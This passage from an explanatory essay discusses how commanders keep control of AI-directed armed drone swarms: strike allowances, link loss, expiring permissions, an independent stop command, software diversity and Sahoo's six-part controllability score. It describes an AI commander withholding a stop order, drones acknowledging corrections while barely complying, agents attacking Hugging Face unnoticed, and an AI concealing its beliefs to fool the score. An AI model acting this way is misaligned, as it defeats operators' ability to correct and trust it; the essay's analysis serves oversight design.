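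The enemy can also exploit these limits. A launcher that drives out of the valley is safe, and four cheap decoys could use up the swarm's allowance. The enemy might also shift the boundary by feeding the drones false satellite positions.

A limit on the number of strikes is hard to enforce when drones can lose contact with each other. If ten armed drones share an allowance of four strikes and jamming splits them into two groups, each group may use the full allowance, and the swarm could make eight strikes. The captain can prevent this by giving four of the drones permission for one strike each before launch. But if one of those four crashes before it strikes, the swarm can make only three strikes, even if a fourth is needed.

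### When the link fails

Designers have to decide in advance what a drone does when it can no longer receive the captain's orders. The safest rule against mistaken attacks is usually to start no new ones. Directive 3000.09 supports this rule, because a weapon that can't finish an attack within its limits must break off or get further input from its operator, which it can't do without a link. The military drawback is that jamming the link can then protect the launchers from attack.

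Drones that stop attacking still have to go somewhere. If they fly home, they may lead the enemy to the captain or run into her own side's air defences, and if they land in the valley, the enemy may collect their warheads.

One compromise is a permission that expires. Suppose each drone may attack for ten minutes at a time, and only a coded message from the captain renews the permission. Once jamming begins, no drone stays armed for more than ten minutes. In the earlier case where her drones did not respond to a recall for forty minutes, they could not have attacked during at least the last thirty. Unlike a stop command, an expiring permission works even when no message gets through. But the enemy can disarm the swarm by jamming the link for only ten minutes. An hour-long permission would keep the drones armed through longer jamming, but could leave the captain unable to stop an attack for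 an hour.

### A stop command the AI can't block

If every order passes through the AI commander, an order to stop could fail to reach the drones because the AI is misaligned and withholds it, or because the AI has crashed. An independent stop command would use a separate receiver on each drone and a small, fixed program that disconnects the warhead's trigger and that the AI commander couldn't change. The directive requires clear procedures for deactivating a weapon's functions, but it doesn't require those procedures to be independent of the AI.

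The extra receiver adds weight and uses power. It is also a tempting target, because an enemy who stole the code could disarm the whole swarm with one message. A strong code reduces this danger, but soldiers may not have it when they need it, just as the Patriot battery lacked the codes for the simpler identity check.

A stop command is also useless to someone who doesn't know she needs it. OpenAI could have shut down its agents at any time during their attack on Hugging Face, but it didn't know about the attack. The captain would also need information that doesn't depend on the AI commander, such as position reports sent directly from each drone.

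### Different software in different units

An army can reduce the danger that the same fault will affect all its units by giving them different software. If a brigade splits its drones evenly between two systems and one wrongly starts attacking lorries, the brigade can ground that half and keep fighting with the rest. This is expensive because the army has to pay for two systems, test them, and train people on both. Unless the two are equally good, half the force also fights with the worse one.

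The Pentagon's September software rules make reusing software across the department the default, according to MeriTalk. Reuse saves money and lets one repair protect every user, but it also spreads undetected faults. Even very different drones may share command software. CSIS reports that Ukraine flies around 400 types of drone and relies on one software system, Delta, to integrate them.

Different programs can also check each other within a single drone. Suppose two separately built programs each mistake 1 in 100 lorries for a launcher and recognise 90 per cent of real launchers. If their errors are independent and both must agree before an attack, the drone mistakes 1 lorry in 10,000 but recognises only 81 per cent of launchers. If developers trained both programs on the same pictures, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and requiring them to agree would prevent far fewer attacks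 on lorries.

### A score for control

A boundary or stop command does nothing until something has gone badly wrong, but control can also weaken gradually. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes measuring it throughout a mission. The framework covers six failures of military AI agents:

1. The agent understands an order differently from the person who gave it.
2. It accepts a correction but replans so that little changes.
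3. It trusts its own evidence over its operator's judgement.
4. Its small, permitted steps add up to something irreversible.
5. The operator's picture of what it is doing goes out of date.
6. One compromised agent makes its neighbours defensive, their resistance to correction makes them look suspicious in turn, and the operator loses control of the group.

Each failure has a measure from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. For corrections, it is the change in behaviour that the agent made divided by the change that the operator intended, compared with a target. For irreversible steps, every action uses up part of a budget that the commander sets, and the measure is the share that remains. The overall score equals the weakest of the six:

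score = min(n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅, n₆)

Above 0.8, the mission continues normally. Between 0.6 and 0.8, the commander checks the agents more often, and between 0.4 and 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions. Below 0.4, each action needs explicit authorisation, and below 0.2, the agents switch to a preset safe behaviour. Software outside the agents enforces these restrictions.

Sahoo illustrates the score with eight surveillance drones watching a contested river crossing:

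| Measure | Start | 23 minutes | 28 minutes | 33 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of orders | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Effect of corrections | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Agreement with the operator's assessment | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Irreversibility budget left | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Freshness of the last update | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Share of drones responding consistently | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
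| Score | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

After 23 minutes the enemy feeds in false sensor data suggesting a valuable target near the crossing, and three drones treat it as real. Five minutes later the commander tells all eight to disregard the target. One acknowledges the order but redirects only 40 per cent of its sensor time. The score falls to 0.58, and the system limits every drone to reversible actions. The commander then resets the conclusions the noncompliant drone had drawn from the false data, and by 45 minutes the score has recovered to 0.86.

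At the worst moment, the six measures averaged 0.78, which would not have triggered the restriction. Taking the minimum is more cautious, but a single bad reading can restrict the whole swarm.

Sahoo invented all these numbers for illustration and reports no field test. Some of them don't follow from the framework's own formulas. The drone that made only 40 per cent of the intended change scored 0.67, which implies a target of 60 per cent. The figures before and after imply a target of 100 per cent, which would have lowered the score to 0.40, at the edge of the level where every action needs authorisation. The irreversibility budget can only shrink during a mission, so a score of 0.71 at 33 minutes couldn't rise to 0.86 unless the commander roughly doubled the budget, which the scenario doesn't mention. The score therefore depends heavily on targets and budgets that somebody has to choose.

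The time since the last update would be the easiest to measure in combat, because it needs only a clock. Counting the drones that respond is also fairly easy, though a jammed drone and a disobedient one can look the same. The effect of a correction is measurable if the order was to move five kilometres east, but much less so if it was to be careful near the village. To measure disagreement, the captain would have to put a number on her confidence about every important object in the valley, and she may hardly have time to look at them.

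Jamming would also lower the score of a swarm that was working perfectly. If a drone misses a scheduled update, the framework restricts it to reversible actions, which rules out an attack. Because the measure of disagreement uses the confidence each agent reports, an AI commander that concealed what it believed could score close to 1.
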